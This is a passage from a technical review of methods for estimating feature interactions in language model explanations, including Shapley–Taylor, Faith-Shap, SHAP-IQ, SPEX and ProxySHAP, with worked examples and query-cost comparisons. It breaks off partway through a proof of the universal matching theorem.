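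Tsai and colleagues accept efficiency but reject interaction distribution. They imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair reduces the group's total by 0.1 because its members may not get along. One would expect an interaction near −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1, which would mean that people work better together. The sign is positive because Shapley–Taylor scores each person by what they earn alone, which is 0, so the group's total of 5.5 has to be divided among the 55 pairs.

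If each pair costs 0.2 instead, the full group earns 0 and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0. A group of five earns 3, so the function is far from flat, but the Shapley–Taylor scores don't show this. Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair. This failure is a serious problem for text because Shapley–Taylor scores a word by the model's response to it when all the other words are masked, which may have little to do with the word's effect in a sentence.

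Faith-Shap also gives awkward scores for some functions. For the function with three features and an extra c, it gives c/2 to each pair and 1 − c/6 to each feature, exactly the scores that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise in the adjusted Shapley index. For the majority vote, it gives 0 to each pair and 1/3 to each feature. In general, Faith-Shap gives the pairs inside a large positive interaction a combined score greater than the interaction's coefficient, and lowers the scores of the single features to keep the total correct. With ten features and a coefficient of 1, the pairs receive about 2.45 in total and the features about −1.45.

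These scores are easier to justify as predictions. In the worked example, Faith-Shap gives −1.5 to "never", −1.5 to "fails" and 0.5 to "impress". It gives 3.5 to the pair "never" and "fails", and 0.5 to each of the other pairs. Its predictions are exact for the full and fully masked phrases and off by 0.5 for each of the six partial phrases. Shapley–Taylor predicts the three single words exactly but is off by 1 for each two-word phrase. Its total squared error is 3, compared with 1.5 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap's error was bound to be lower because its regression minimises total squared error.

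Sarpong and Commey say of single-feature methods that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Both indices here satisfy efficiency and still disagree about the sign of a pair, so efficiency can't decide between them. The regression criterion has a practical advantage for a language model because an analyst can mask the text in new ways and check whether the scores predict the new outputs. Shapley–Taylor suits the narrower purpose of dividing up the coefficients of the larger sets without changing the single-word effects.

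### Sampling random orderings

Computing any of these indices exactly requires the output scores of all 2ⁿ kept sets, so for all but short texts analysts estimate them from a sample. The oldest method samples random orderings. For Shapley–Taylor, each ordering gives one second difference for every pair. Pairs share many of the kept sets, but one ordering still takes as many queries as a complete leave-two-out test (5,051 for 100 words) and yields only one random context per pair.

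The Shapley interaction index needs a different procedure because it treats the pair as one player. A random ordering therefore samples only the pairs that are adjacent in it. For 100 words, one ordering takes 200 queries and covers 99 of the 4,950 pairs. Sampling every pair once takes at least 10,000 queries, and each estimate would still rest on a single context, which is too few for a useful average.

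Tsai and colleagues compared these procedures with their regression on 50 film reviews of 15 words each. The model was a BERT classifier, and they computed the true indices by querying it on all 32,768 kept sets of every review. The Shapley interaction index needed about 3,960 queries to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, Shapley–Taylor needed 2,781 and Faith-Shap needed 887. This is good evidence for regression on short texts, but weaker evidence that Faith-Shap is easier to estimate than the other indices, because only Faith-Shap was estimated by regression, with a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero.

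### Using every query for every pair

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) replaced these separate procedures with one estimator that works for any cardinal interaction index, meaning any index whose context weights depend only on how many features the context contains. All four pair indices qualify. SHAP-IQ also estimates the variance of each score, so an analyst can see whether a pair's interaction is distinguishable from sampling error.

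The method rests on a rearrangement. A second difference adds the scores of kept sets that contain both members of the pair or neither, and subtracts the scores of those that contain exactly one. Averaging over all contexts therefore turns the index into one long weighted sum, in which the score of every kept set appears once. For m randomly drawn kept sets, the estimate for a pair is

average of [± f(S) × w(k) / P(S)]

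Here k is the number of features in S outside the pair, w(k) is the weight of a context of that size, and P(S) is the probability of drawing S. The sign is plus if S contains both or neither of the pair and minus if it contains only one. Dividing by P(S) corrects for drawing some kept sets more often than others. Each query can now be reused for every pair, because only the sign and the weight have to be recalculated.

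In the Banzhaf case, if each feature stays with probability one half, w(k)/P(S) is always 4, so the estimate is four times the average signed score. In the worked example, the eight signed scores for "never" and "fails" add up to 7, so their average is 7/8 and the estimate is 3.5.

Reuse adds noise. A SHAP-IQ estimate averages whole output scores, which may be much larger than the interaction being estimated. Even if the model returned 1 for every masked text, each draw would contribute +4 or −4 to the Banzhaf estimate, and the contributions would cancel only over many draws. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the interactions unchanged and often reduces this noise. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) goes further and subtracts a fitted function.

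They also prove how quickly the noise grows. Their bound applies to size-uniform sampling, which first draws the number of features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws a random set of that size. If M is the largest absolute output score, the variance of an estimated Shapley interaction is at most of the order

M² × log n / m for a single feature

M² × n / m for a pair

For a set of s ≥ 2 features, nˢ⁻¹ replaces n. A model that always returns the same score reaches these rates, so no better guarantee is possible for this combination of estimator and sampling.

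The factor n comes from a few rare kept sets. The Shapley index gives nearly complete contexts as much total weight as contexts of any other size. In a text of 100 words, exactly one kept set omits only "never" and "fails". Size-uniform sampling draws it about once in 500,000 queries, and the estimator then multiplies that set's score by 5,050. One such draw can outweigh all the other draws in the estimate for that pair.

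For 100 features and scores no larger than 1, the exact expression behind the bound gives a variance after m queries of up to 10.5/m for a single feature and 223/m for a pair. Even a standard error of 0.1, which is a tenth of the full range when scores run from 0 to 1, therefore takes about 1,050 queries for single features and 22,300 for pairs in the worst case.

Many of these queries are needed because one sample has to serve all pairs. Thies and colleagues show that if the sampling probabilities match the index's weights for one pair, the variance for that pair is at most 16M²/m, however long the text. For the Shapley index, each pair would then need its own sample. The Banzhaf index gives all kept sets equal weight for every pair, so one sample drawn by coin flips works for all of them. It needs at most 1,600 queries for a standard error of 0.1 on each pair. This advantage depends on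 the coin-flip sampling, because the Banzhaf variance grows with the square root of n under size-uniform sampling.

Banzhaf's low cost is a strong practical reason to use it when every query costs money. But nearly all of its contexts lack about half of the words. An interaction that appears only in an almost complete sentence therefore barely affects the Banzhaf score, and contexts sampled by coin flips would almost never reveal it.

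### Stratification and regression

Two methods from 2024 are designed to reduce the noise for a given number of queries. One of them, SVARM-IQ, uses stratification. It averages the scores within groups of similar kept sets, then combines the group averages. Suppose the sets are grouped by the number of words present and by which members of the pair are among them. If a model always returns 1, the average in every group is 1, and the positive and negative terms cancel exactly. Random variation remains within each group, but the estimate no longer depends on how many kept sets of each kind were sampled.

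KernelSHAP-IQ extends weighted regression to the Shapley interaction index. Much like Faith-Shap, it predicts the output scores from single features and interactions, so it uses the relations between pairs instead of estimating each pair separately. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but say it needs too much computation when there are many interactions to fit. They call SHAP-IQ fast but inaccurate. They were promoting a competing method, but the variance bound supports their judgement of SHAP-IQ.

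### The cost of listing every interaction

Regression requires at least as many queries as unknown scores, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. An explanation with a constant, all single features and all pairs has 5,051 unknowns for 100 words and 500,501 for 1,000 words. Computation grows even faster than the number of queries. For pairs, ordinary least squares with m queries and n words takes work proportional to m × n⁴, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 16 even with the same number of queries.

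SHAP-IQ can run with fewer queries than pairs, but it returns a non-zero estimate for nearly every pair, including those that don't interact. If no pairs interacted and the errors were independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 499,500 estimates for a 1,000-word text would typically be almost five standard errors from zero. A ranked list of the strongest pairs could therefore be mostly noise. Including triples adds more than 166 million estimates.

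For these reasons, most tests of the indices use very short inputs. Thies and colleagues calculated exact values, which requires querying every kept set, only for inputs of up to 25 features. Inputs in their film-review task had 14 features. They recommend correcting a fitted model by sample reuse mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs, they recommend it only if the number of queries far exceeds n for pairs or n² for triples. In their experiments on medium-sized inputs, this meant more than 10,000 queries.

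In their text experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided the problem by analyzing fewer words. They selected a few influential words with Integrated Gradients, a single-feature method that needs a model's gradients, and then calculated the Shapley–Taylor index exactly for those words. With a black box, one could select words by estimated Shapley values instead, but this can discard the words that matter most to a study of interactions. For example, if a word lowers the score by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 when one particular other word is present, its Shapley value is 0. The selection would drop it, even though the two words have an interaction of 2.

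## Fitting a sparse model to the masked outputs

An analyst can avoid estimating every pair by assuming that at most a few hundred interactions are large enough to matter. The analyst then fits a surrogate model containing only those interactions to the masked outputs and takes the pairwise estimates from it.

This approach is attractive because, as with Faith-Shap, the analyst can find out whether the surrogate is wrong by testing its predictions on new masks. The usual measure is faithfulness (R²), the share of the variance in the model's scores on those masks that the surrogate predicts. Kang and colleagues calculated it from 10,000 random test masks per input.

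### The Fourier expansion

The surrogate needs building blocks. A Möbius coefficient adds to the score only when every feature in its set is present. A Fourier coefficient always contributes, but its sign depends on whether the kept set contains an even or an odd number of the set's features. This even-or-odd property is called parity. The expansion is

f(S) = sum over all sets T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

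where |S ∩ T| is the number of features in T that are kept. The coefficients come from the same signs applied to the scores:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × sum over all kept sets S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

For the three words in the worked example, the rule gives:

| Set | Fourier coefficient | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.125 | – |
| never | −0.125 | 1.4% |
| fails | −0.125 | 1.4% |
| impress | −0.375 | 12.7% |
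| never, fails | +0.875 | 69.0% |
| never, impress | +0.125 | 1.4% |
| fails, impress | +0.125 | 1.4% |
| never, fails, impress | −0.375 | 12.7% |

"Impress" raises the score on average, but its coefficient is negative (−0.375) because its term changes sign when the word is kept. Keeping the word raises the score by an average of −2 × (−0.375) = 0.75.

A pair's Fourier coefficient is one quarter of its Banzhaf interaction. To see why, take the second difference of each term in the expansion. If T lacks i or j, its term cancels. If T contains both, the term has one sign when both or neither are present and the opposite sign when only one is, so the second difference counts it four times with the same sign. This gives

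Δᵢⱼ f(context) = 4 × sum over all T containing i and j of (−1)^(number of other features of T in the context) × F(T)

Every term with a third feature is positive in half of the contexts and negative in the other half, so it averages to zero over all contexts. The average interaction is therefore 4 × F({i, j}), which is the Banzhaf interaction. For "never" and "fails" it is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5, as before. The same formula also gives the interaction in a single context. It is 4 × (0.875 + 0.375) = 5 with "impress" kept and 4 × (0.875 − 0.375) = 2 with "impress" masked.

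One fitted surrogate can therefore be used to compute the scores for each of the other views. Kang and colleagues derive the conversions to the Shapley, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and Möbius scores. For example, to get the Shapley interaction of a pair, one adds to the pair's own coefficient a third of the coefficient of every four-feature set that contains the pair, a fifth of the coefficient of every such six-feature set, and so on, then multiplies the total by four. Sets with an odd number of features contribute nothing.

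The third column of the table depends on orthogonality. If every mask is equally likely, the variance of the output score is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. A surrogate with only the constant, "impress" and the pair "never fails" has an R² of 0.82, but it gives the pair an interaction of 3.5 in every context, when the actual interaction is 2 in some contexts and 5 in others.

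The same property limits how wrong a surrogate's coefficients can be. The squared errors of all the coefficients add up to the variance that the surrogate fails to predict. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and R² is 0.9, no coefficient is off by more than 0.32. But a pair's interaction is four times its coefficient, so the estimate for a single pair could still be off by as much as 1.26. A high R² therefore means that few coefficients can have large errors, but it is weaker evidence about any particular pair.

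### Why noise favours Fourier coefficients

Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier to Möbius coefficients because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the Fourier coefficients. A pair's Möbius coefficient depends on only four scores, so its error stays at 2σ, where σ is the typical error of one score, however many other masked versions the analyst queries. For a set of five features, the error is 5.7σ. A Fourier coefficient averages all the scores with equal weight. With 1,600 random masks, the noise contributes an error of about σ/40 to the coefficient and σ/10 to the Banzhaf interaction.

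Five of the same researchers had published an algorithm in 2024 that searched for sparse Möbius coefficients, and they report that noise made it fail in practice. They add that a Fourier surrogate can still be converted to Möbius coefficients afterwards. The conversion brings back some of the difficulty, though, because a pair's Möbius coefficient is four times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of every set that contains the pair, so their errors accumulate.

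### Collapsing the interactions into a few sums

When the list of candidate feature sets is short enough, Kang and colleagues fit all the Fourier coefficients at once with the LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. They found that this usually predicted the outputs for unseen masks better than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. But a text with 100 features has about 79 million sets of up to five features, which is too many for the LASSO, so they designed SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) to find the large coefficients without listing the candidates.

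SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small sets of features (low order). It chooses the masks in advance so that it can identify these sets from the outputs.

Each feature first receives a random label of b bits. There is one query for each possible choice of bit positions, and a feature stays in the text if its label has an odd number of 1s in the chosen positions. Suppose b is 2 and the labels are 10 for "never", 01 for "fails" and 11 for "impress". The four queries are then:

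| Chosen positions | Words kept | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| first | never, impress | −1 |
| second | fails, impress | −1 |
| both | never, fails | 0 |

A set of features also has a label, which is the bit-by-bit sum of its members' labels, with 1 + 1 = 0. "Never" and "fails" together have the label 11, the same as "impress" alone. A small Fourier transform of the four scores gives one number per label, the sum of the coefficients of all sets with that label. Engineers call this aliasing. For the label 11, the transform gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, which is 0.875 for the pair plus −0.375 for "impress".

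With b = 8, the 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients of a 100-word text fall into 256 sums. If only 100 coefficients are large and their labels behave like independent random draws, about 68% of the large coefficients will be the only large one in their sum. The sums would be useless if most coefficients were large.

### Identifying a set from its sign changes

To find which set the one large coefficient in a sum belongs to, SPEX repeats the same queries after switching some features from kept to masked or from masked to kept. This change, called a shift, reverses the sign of a set's coefficient if it switches an odd number of the set's members, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

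In the example, the sum for the label 11 was 0.5. Switching either "never" or "fails" changes it to −1.25, and switching "impress" changes it to +1.25. The sign reverses for "never" and "fails" but not for "impress", so the dominant set is the pair "never fails". The signs are correct even though the coefficient of "impress" is mixed into each of these sums.

Switching one feature at a time would take 100 shifts for 100 features. SPEX uses 40 shifts that each switch many features at once, and a BCH code determines which features each shift switches. Such codes add check bits to digital messages so that a receiver can correct a limited number of errors. SPEX treats the signs of the shifted sums as the check bits for a message of 100 zeros and ones, which shows which features belong to the set.

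The list is unknown, so the decoder starts with 100 zeros. For a pair, that guess is wrong in only two places. With t = 5, the code can correct five errors in total, so it can also correct up to three wrong signs among the 40. An interaction among five features uses all five corrections and leaves none for wrong signs, so the method relies on the assumption that interactions are of low order. Kang and colleagues also use a second decoder that tries reversing the least certain signs, those whose sums are close to zero, and it can sometimes recover a set that the basic decoder misses.

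Some large coefficients will share a sum and be hard to decode. SPEX therefore assigns the labels three times independently. A set that shares its sum with another in one assignment will probably be alone in a second. Once the decoder identifies the set there, the algorithm estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the sums in all three assignments, which may leave another set alone in its sum. This procedure, called message passing, repeats until no more sets can be decoded. With 100 large coefficients, about 97% are alone in at least one assignment before any subtraction.

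The number of queries is roughly

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n

where C = 3 is the number of label assignments. For 100 features and b = 8, the exact count is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488, because each assignment needs the 40 shifts and one unshifted version. Longer texts add little. At 1,000 features, the count is 43,008. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the queries can run in parallel, but SPEX cannot use early results to choose better masks.

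### How sparse the outputs are

The results support the sparsity assumption better for classification than for generated answers. On film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX predicted the output of DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, with an average of 118 coefficients and an R² of 0.87. For generated answers, Kang and colleagues scored how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, was to produce its original answer. On paragraphs of 64 to 127 words with questions that required counting or arithmetic, SPEX used an average of 56 coefficients and had an R² of 0.51. On inputs of 64 to 127 sentences from HotpotQA, which asks questions about Wikipedia articles, it used an average of 73 coefficients and had an R² of 0.63.

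The small number of coefficients is not independent evidence of sparsity, since the method can only return sets that it decodes. R² is a better test, and for the arithmetic questions the fitted model leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Random word choice cannot account for this, because the score was the likelihood of one fixed answer. The unexplained variance must come from many small interactions, from large ones that SPEX missed, or from errors in the estimated coefficients. The algorithm also has no theoretical guarantee that would help to decide between these explanations. Kang and colleagues left the theoretical analysis to future work. The older sparse transform from which they developed SPEX failed on every problem they tried.

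### Fitting trees first

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) consider tens of thousands of queries too many for large models. Their method replaces the designed masks with random ones and the decoder with an ordinary machine-learning model.

It has four steps:

1. Keep each feature with probability one half, query the model, and repeat with fresh masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees fitted one after another, each to the errors that the earlier trees leave. The features are the inputs and the output score is the target.
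3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the original scores by regression, if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

The third step, extracting the coefficients from the tree, is exact and needs no further queries. For example, a tree might split first on whether "never" is present and then on whether "fails" is, and predict the average score in each of the four cases. Suppose these averages are 0.5 with neither word, −1 with either one alone and 1 with both. At each split, the extraction combines the coefficients of the two branches. Half their sum gives the coefficients of the terms that exclude the feature at the split, and half their difference (masked branch minus kept branch) gives the coefficients of the terms that include it.

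The split on "fails" gives a coefficient of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 in the branch without "never" and (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 in the branch with it. The pair's coefficient is half the difference, (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, which matches the table. For a collection of trees, each coefficient is the sum of its values across the trees.

(Readers who use the conversion table in *ProxySPEX* should know that it gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2 times the Fourier coefficient for sets of every size. That factor is correct for a single feature. For a pair it is 4, as the derivation by Kang and colleagues shows.)

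A tree with d levels of splits can have up to 4ᵈ coefficients, but most are unnecessary. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and image captions.

Butler and colleagues set the number of queries at α × n × log₂ n, with α between 2 and 8. The rule is adapted from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, in which the required sample grows with the number of large coefficients and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Using it here assumes that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to the length of the text. They call the rule a heuristic, since the theorems do not apply directly.

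### Hierarchy

The trees can work with fewer queries only if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction among several features comes with large coefficients for smaller subsets of those features. The tree-fitting algorithm is greedy and selects each split for its immediate improvement, so it finds the pair "a" and "b" most easily if "a" has an effect of its own.

Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they remove one feature at a time from its feature set and compute the share of the resulting smaller sets whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these shares. For example, suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three sets each count as 1, and {1, 3} counts as 1/2 because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The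 rate is therefore 7/8.

The rate was above 80% on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions for every number of coefficients considered. The surrogates came from SPEX, with enough queries to bring R² above 0.9. A related measure, the share of sets that can be built by adding one feature at a time with every intermediate set also on the list, was close to 100%.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. It comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, and neither model generates text. The rate also counts each individual feature as fully hierarchical as long as the constant is among the largest coefficients. A model with no interactions would then score 100%, so a list of mostly single words will have a high rate even if its few pairs are isolated. A rate computed only on pairs and larger sets would be more informative.

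The worked example is not hierarchical. Its three largest coefficients belong to "never fails", "impress" and the triple. Removing one feature at a time from these sets gives six smaller sets, of which only "never fails" is among the three, and the direct subset rate is 1/9. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a double negative, the standard illustration of why interactions matter, can have the structure that suits trees least.

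Butler and colleagues claim that their method matches the faithfulness of SPEX with a tenth of the queries. They plot this comparison for the sentiment and captioning tasks. Running time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be closer to tenfold for a large model whose queries take up most of the running time, provided that its interactions are as hierarchical as those of the two small models.

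*ProxySPEX* also found that SPEX was competitive with a single-feature LASSO only at the largest query budgets tested. Kang and colleagues had reported good results for SPEX with few queries, but their inputs had 16 to 63 features, compared with 60 to 512 in *ProxySPEX*. The two findings are compatible if SPEX's smaller query budgets are enough only for short inputs.

### Exact indices from the trees

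ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also starts by fitting trees, but it computes the index directly from the leaves instead of using Fourier coefficients. A leaf is the end of a path through a tree, and it applies to a masked text if certain features are present and certain others are absent. Each leaf contributes its prediction multiplied by a weight to a pair's index. The weight depends only on which index is being computed, how many features must be present, how many must be absent, and how many of the pair are among the absent ones.

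A leaf contributes to the Banzhaf interaction only if its path tests both members of the pair. Its weight has magnitude 4/2ᵈ, where d is the number of different features the path tests, and is negative if the path requires exactly one member of the pair to be absent. In the four-leaf tree above, d is 2 and the weights are +1 or −1, so the interaction is 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5.

The calculation for one pair takes a single pass through the trees. Fourier extraction can produce up to 4ᵈ coefficients for a tree of depth d, or 65,536 for a tree with eight levels. Thies and colleagues measured speed-ups over Fourier extraction from twofold to more than ten-thousandfold, although Fourier extraction was occasionally faster for triples in shallow trees. These speed-ups affect only the computation after the queries are complete. If each query takes a tenth of a second, querying the model takes most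 of the running time with either method.

Speed also affects accuracy indirectly, because ProxySPEX has to discard small Fourier coefficients to make the refitting step manageable. Thies and colleagues kept the largest coefficients, which together made up 95% of the total squared size. As they raised this share towards 100%, ProxySPEX's estimates approached those of ProxySHAP.

### Correcting the trees' errors

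Exact indices of the trees are not exact indices of the language model. Because the indices are linear, the difference between the two has a simple form:

index of f = index of the trees + index of (f − trees)

Thies and colleagues estimate the last term by applying sample reuse to the trees' errors on masks already queried, so the correction needs no new queries. The correction is zero if the trees predict every score perfectly, and the method reduces to SHAP-IQ if they predict nothing. With all 2ⁿ kept sets available, the corrected estimate is exact, unlike the estimate from the trees alone.

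With fewer queries, the correction removes bias but adds noise because it reuses samples, so the advice is to apply it mainly to inputs with fewer than 30 features. At 35,000 queries, it improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions on inputs with up to 90 features, but it stopped helping with pairwise Banzhaf interactions at around 35 features. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with many queries. An analyst with a 100-word text and a few thousand queries should therefore leave the correction out and accept that the estimated pairwise interactions describe the fitted trees rather than the language model.

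Thies and colleagues got more accurate estimates by using the same masks for fitting and correction than by using separate masks for each step. Reusing the masks makes the trees' errors look too small, because the trees have already adapted to those scores. Separate masks avoid this problem but leave fewer masks for each step, which evidently reduced accuracy more.

### The 54 datasets and the single language task

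Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and other estimators on 54 datasets. They report that ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large numbers of queries, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exception was KernelSHAP-IQ, which sometimes had lower error for pairs on inputs of about 30 features when many queries were available.

Only one of the 54 datasets is a language task, and it doesn't involve generated text. Of the others, 46 are tables of data, five are image tasks and two are sets of molecules. The language task is sentiment classification by DistilBERT on 14-word film reviews. A review that short has 16,384 kept sets, so an analyst could query them all.

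The longer inputs in the benchmark also favour tree-based methods. In 24 of the 25 datasets with more than 25 features, the model to be explained uses boosted trees, so a tree-based surrogate is the same kind of model as its target. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to their results on other models, including neural networks and artificial functions, where ProxySHAP kept its advantage.

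The most relevant test of ProxySHAP on longer inputs with text is a separate experiment with CLIP. It used 200 images, each with a caption of about 10 to 30 tokens, giving 60 to 72 features per image-caption pair. The measure was how quickly CLIP's score rose or fell as the explanation's highest-ranked features were added or removed. Uncorrected ProxySHAP gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for the task. The correction took about ten times as long to compute and did not improve the result. This is some evidence that fitted trees work beyond tabular data, although matching a caption to an image is very different from answering a question about a long document.

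Tree settings also matter. With more than 1,000 features, 2,000 shallow trees were much more accurate than the default of 100 deeper ones. The benchmark also ran ProxySPEX with default tree settings, instead of its usual search for good ones, so that both methods fitted the same trees. The benchmark therefore fairly compares how the methods use a given set of trees, but it is a less fair comparison of the methods as published.

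### When the interactions are not sparse or not hierarchical

SPEX degrades quickly as the number of large coefficients grows. If 1,000 large coefficients are spread over 256 sums, only about 2% are alone in their sum under any one label assignment, and about 6% are alone under at least one of the three. The decoder then has too few sets to start from, and subtracting them removes little from most sums. The analyst can increase b, but each additional bit doubles the number of queries. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

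Whether a model is sparse also depends on the basis used. For the question that needs all four of its documents, the Möbius expansion has one non-zero coefficient, but the Fourier expansion has 16, each of size 1/16 and half of them negative. With ten necessary documents, the Fourier expansion has 1,024 coefficients, each smaller than 0.001 in magnitude.

The R² check is little help in this case. With ten necessary documents, a random mask leaves the score at 0 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so an analyst with a few hundred queries would probably see no variation in the score and conclude that the documents don't matter. The same happens when any one of ten documents is enough, except that the score is almost always 1.

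The greedy trees in ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP can also miss some interactions. Suppose the scores are 0 when both or neither of two words are present and −1 when exactly one is. The average is −0.5 whether the first word is present or absent, and the same is true of the second. Splitting on either word alone therefore doesn't improve the tree's predictions, even though splitting on both would predict every score perfectly. The worked example has these scores for "never" and "fails" when "impress" is masked. With a limited sample, chance differences may lead the tree to the right words, but the number of possible wrong splits grows with the length of the text.

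Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with an artificial function that had ten large coefficients, each for a random set of five features, and none for the smaller sets inside them. Boosted trees predicted it poorly, although they had clearly beaten random forests, neural networks and the LASSO on a version that included all the smaller sets. SPEX should be better suited to the first function, since ten coefficients are sparse enough to separate and order five is just within the range of its decoder. An analyst can at least detect this failure from a low R² on new masks and switch methods.

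### Query budgets

The table gives the number of queries for one input. The budgets for ProxySPEX follow from its rule, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Method | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, full text as context | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| Every pair, two contexts (Archipelago) | 10,102 | 1,001,002 |
| SPEX, b = 4 | 1,968 | 2,688 |
| SPEX, b = 6 | 7,872 | 10,752 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 43,008 |
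| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 1,330 | 19,930 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 5,320 | 79,730 |

Butler and colleagues say SPEX takes about 20,000 queries for 100 features, fewer than the 31,488 that Kang and colleagues list for b = 8, the setting in their main experiments. ProxySHAP has no fixed query budget and can use the same random masks as ProxySPEX.

At 100 features, testing every pair in the full text takes less than a sixth as many queries as SPEX with b = 8, and about as many as ProxySPEX with α = 8. A surrogate at this length therefore has to be justified by what its queries measure, since exhaustive testing covers only one context per pair and cannot detect how a third word changes the result. SPEX with b = 8 starts to need fewer queries than exhaustive testing at 266 features.

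At 1,000 features, ProxySPEX with α = 8 needs more queries than SPEX with b = 8, because its budget allows for more large coefficients in longer texts. With b fixed at 8, SPEX uses the same 256 sums per assignment for 1,000 words as for 100. As film reviews got longer, the number of coefficients SPEX recovered fell from 118 (64 to 127 words) to 82 (over 1,000 words), and its R² fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

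## Interactions as AND and OR rules the model uses

A surrogate with a high R² predicts how a model responds to masked text, and an analyst can use it without assuming anything about how the model produces its outputs. Quanshi Zhang, Wen Shen and their co-authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University make the stronger claim that the few large Möbius coefficients of an input are the inference patterns the network itself uses. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to language models and report that a small number of patterns can account for a model's scores on every masked version of a sentence.

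On this view, an interaction is a rule. For example, if "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" are all present, the model adds a fixed amount to the score for a meaning like "heavy rain", and if any of the four words is missing, it adds nothing.

### AND interactions and OR interactions

An AND interaction affects the score only when all its features are in the kept set, and its size is the Möbius coefficient. AND interactions describe redundancy badly because they need many terms to express a simple rule. If any one of ten documents is enough to answer a question, the Möbius expansion has 1,023 coefficients, each +1 or −1.

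An OR interaction adds its effect as soon as at least one of its features is kept. For a set T, with N as the full set of features, its size is

OR(T) = −1 × sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × f(N without R)

This is the Möbius formula with "kept" and "masked" swapped and the sign reversed. For the ten documents, it gives +1 for the set of all ten and 0 for every other set.

For a pair, the AND interaction is the second difference with everything else masked. The OR interaction is the negative of the second difference with everything else kept. Archipelago tests these same two contexts. In the worked example, "never" and "fails" have an AND interaction of 2 if the whole output score is explained with AND interactions alone, and an OR interaction of −5 if it is explained with OR interactions alone.

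### Splitting the score between the two types

Most outputs probably mix both patterns, so Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, divide the score into two parts:

f_and(S) = ½ f(S) + γ(S)

f_or(S) = ½ f(S) − γ(S)

Each kept set S has one adjustable number, γ(S). The AND interactions come from the first part and the OR interactions from the second. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, which favours a few large ones.

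*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows why the split matters with an example. It has five features and a score made of four rules, each worth 1: three AND rules and one OR rule between the fourth and fifth features. An analyst who allows only AND rules needs six, because "4 or 5" becomes "4, plus 5, minus both". Both descriptions give the right score for every set of kept features. The optimiser selects the one with the OR rule because the sizes of its effects add up to 4 rather than 6.

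However, the criterion can't always distinguish two independent words from a pair joined by two rules. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score and do not interact. Two single-word rules describe this, with a total size of 2. One AND rule and one OR rule for the pair, each worth 1, also describe it with a total size of 2. Either word alone triggers the OR rule, and both words together trigger both rules.

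The pairwise interaction itself does not have this problem. For any context T, it is the sum of the AND interactions of the pair with any features in T, minus the sum of the OR interactions of the pair with any of the masked features:

Δᵢⱼ f(T) = sum over subsets L of T of AND({i, j} with L) − sum over subsets M of the masked features of OR({i, j} with M)

For the two independent words, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. Every exact split gives the same second difference, so an analyst interested in pairs should calculate that difference rather than just read off the strongest rules.

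### The universal matching theorem

The theorem that supports this approach states that the interactions reproduce the output for every masked version of the input. For any kept set S,

f(S) = f(none) + sum of AND(T) over all non-empty T inside S + sum of OR(T) over all T that share a feature with S

For two features, i and j, the proof takes a few lines. Write g for f_and and h for f_or. The AND interactions are

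AND(i) = g(i) − g(none)

AND(j) = g(j) − g(none)

AND(i, j) = g(i, j) − g(i) − g(j) + g(none)

With only i kept, the sum is g(none) + AND(i) = g(i). With both kept, all three interactions apply and everything cancels except g(i, j). The OR interactions are

OR(i) = h(i, j) − h(j)

OR(j) = h(i, j) − h(i)

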